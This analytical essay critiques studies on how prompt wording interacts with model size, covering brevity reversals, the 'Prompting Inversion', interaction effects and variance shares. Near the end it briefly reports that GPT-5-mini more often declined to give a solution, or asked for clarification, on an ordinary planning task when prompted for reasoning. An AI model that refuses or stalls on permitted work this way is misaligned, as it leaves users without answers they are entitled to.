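*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* takes the reversals as proof that large models have "superior latent capabilities" which standard prompts hide. A simpler account is that long answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. The two accounts overlap. If Llama 3.1 405B solves a problem in 50 words but fails in 200, its weights could evidently already produce the right answer, and the instruction to be brief only removed an obstacle.

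Calling one group "superior" requires comparing each group under the prompt that suits it best. Over all five benchmarks, the small models score 84.4% with the standard prompt and the large ones score 66.5% with the brief prompt, a difference of about 18 points. For the two benchmarks with a reversal, the paper gives only the gaps. Part of the reversal may come from the brief prompt lowering the small models' scores.

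Answer length alone can't explain the differences in accuracy either. The direct prompt produced even shorter answers than the brief one (a median of 57 tokens against 78 in the large models), but its accuracy was lower. Writing out some reasoning helped, as it did in gpt-oss.

An even simpler possible explanation is the way the answers were scored. On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the standard prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:". It never asked for a letter, yet the scoring program looked for one and marked the response wrong if it found none. The brief prompt asked for "just the letter" and one sentence. A large model that explained its choice in prose under the standard prompt could therefore go from wrong to right under the brief one without choosing a different answer. BoolQ is a useful comparison because its standard prompt already asked for only "Yes"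 or "No", and the brief prompt did not narrow the gap there.

The paper's manual check of 200 random responses found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. That is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole, but less so for the 115 problems selected because large models failed on them. An error rate of 1.5% over all 46,035 responses would mean about 690 misread responses. If all of them were on those 115 problems, they would make up almost a fifth of the responses there.

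A second check, a manual review of 100 failures by large models, supports the paper more. Long but faulty reasoning accounted for 76% of the failures on GSM8K and 82% of those on BoolQ. It accounted for only 43% on ARC-Easy and 41% on CommonsenseQA, the two benchmarks where brevity closed the gap most in absolute terms.

The way the problems were selected probably exaggerates the gain as well. The 115 problems are in the sample because large models did badly on them under one prompt. Some of those failures will have been due to that prompt's wording, and almost any new prompt would fix some of them. Testing a reworded prompt that didn't limit answer length would have shown how much of the 26-point gain came from brevity.

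The paper also reports model sizes inconsistently. It counts 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four. Two of the four "large" models in the brevity test fall below that size, at 32 and 67 billion. The strongest evidence for a real reversal is the GSM8K result, because GSM8K has no answer letters to miss, but that result rests on 13 problems.

### A constraint that stops helping

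Brevity helped the larger models most, but in another experiment a set of rules lost its benefit as the models got stronger. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave GSM8K problems to three OpenAI models with three prompts: the bare question, a request to think step by step, and the set of rules. The rules required the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense, show all its arithmetic and mark its final answer.

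| Accuracy (%) | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion" because the rules are guardrails for GPT-4o but handcuffs for GPT-5. "Harm" is a strong word for the effect on GPT-5, which did worse with the rules than with the plain request to think step by step, but exactly as well as with no instructions.

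The reasons offered for it are plausible, since a ban on common sense can cause errors when a problem takes some common sense to understand. One problem states that Ben's phone is "two times older" than a phone that is one year old. Under the rules, GPT-5 interpreted this as one year plus two, though the phrase ordinarily means twice as old. In another problem, it did not assume that lemonade sold "at the same price" cost the same per cup.

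The evidence for GPT-4o is weak, though. Its four-point advantage comes from four problems and one run of each prompt. Four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight, so the advantage could be chance. GPT-5 scored 97% with the rules on 100 problems and 94% on the full set, so a sample of 100 can easily be off by 3 points. The difference between GPT-5's two prompts on the full set, 48 errors against 79, is much less likely to be chance.

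Some of the case studies also don't support the conclusion. In one presented as a failure of the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o reached the correct answer of 540 metres.

GPT-5 also had little room to improve. Asking for steps added 5 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and only 2.4 to GPT-5's on the full set, but it removed a similar share of their errors, 5 of 12 (42%) for GPT-4o and 31 of 79 (39%) for GPT-5. The effect of this prompt therefore depends on the model when measured in accuracy points, but hardly at all when measured as the share of errors removed. The effect of the rules depends on the model by both measures, since they removed 9 of GPT-4o's 12 errors and none of GPT-5's 79.

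The measured effect of a prompt also depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) sorts earlier studies by what their baseline prompt asked for, and lists Khan's baseline as the question alone with a free reply. Under such a prompt, a model can reason without being told to, so an instruction to reason will seem to add less than it would if the baseline had asked for only the answer.

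These comparisons don't isolate parameter count. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and they also differ in training, so the changes from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 show the effect of using a stronger model.

### What an interaction does to the question

When a prompt has different effects on different models, neither prompt nor model has a single effect to compare. The brevity experiment is a good illustration, whatever the cause of its gains. The interaction is the change in the large models minus the change in the small ones:

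$$(66.5 - 40.2) - (81.3 - 84.4) = 26.3 - (-3.1) = 29.4$$

The effects of brevity and model size can't each be stated in one number, because each depends on the other. Brevity adds 26 points for one group of models and takes off 3 for the other, so the average gain of 11.6 points describes neither group. Large models trail small ones by 44 points with one prompt and by 15 with the other.

The same problem affects the variance shares. In the plastic-bottle study, 12.07% of the variation in originality depends on the particular pairing of model and prompt. It could be added to either the prompt's share or the model's, and neither choice is more correct. Adding it to the prompt's share gives 48.5%, ahead of the model's 40.9%, while adding it to the model's share gives 53.0% and widens the model's lead.

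Prompting and model size do not always interact in the same way. In the clearest result within one model family, smaller models gained more from detailed prompts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave three sizes of Llama 3.1 the same detailed prompts, written by GPT-4o. The gains were 7.88% for the 8B model, 5.33% for the 70B and 3.95% for the 405B, so in this comparison a fuller prompt made up for some of the missing parameters.

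Other tasks give the opposite result. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked three models to calculate the flow of electricity in a small network and varied the format of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the three, gained most from the best format and lost most from the worst. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were off by more than 20% in at least 90% of cases, whatever the format. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), asking for a chain of thought helped GPT-5-Thinking but harmed GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini also declined to give a solution, or asked for clarification, much more often.

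Similar prompts can affect even the same model differently. Step-by-step prompting improved GPT-4o's arithmetic in Khan's test, but *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that it helped GPT-4o little or not at all, and sometimes made it perform worse. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared eight techniques and found that the main difference was between prompts that ask for reasoning and prompts that don't. In one group of models, no technique beat the plain prompt overall.

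The power-flow study suggests that a prompt matters most when a model can do the task but doesn't do it reliably, which could reconcile many of these results. If the task is far too hard, no wording helps, which may be why worked examples did nothing useful for the smallest Pythia model. If the task is easy, as grade-school maths is for GPT-5, there is little left to gain, and a clumsy rule can only make the answers worse.

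On this view, more parameters can make a model either more or less responsive to a prompt, depending on how often it could already do the task. The prompt matters more when a model goes from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, and less as it comes to succeed nearly every time. Better training can have the same effect without changing the model's size. The pattern doesn't explain every effect of a prompt, such as the harm done when one makes GPT-5-mini decline to answer.
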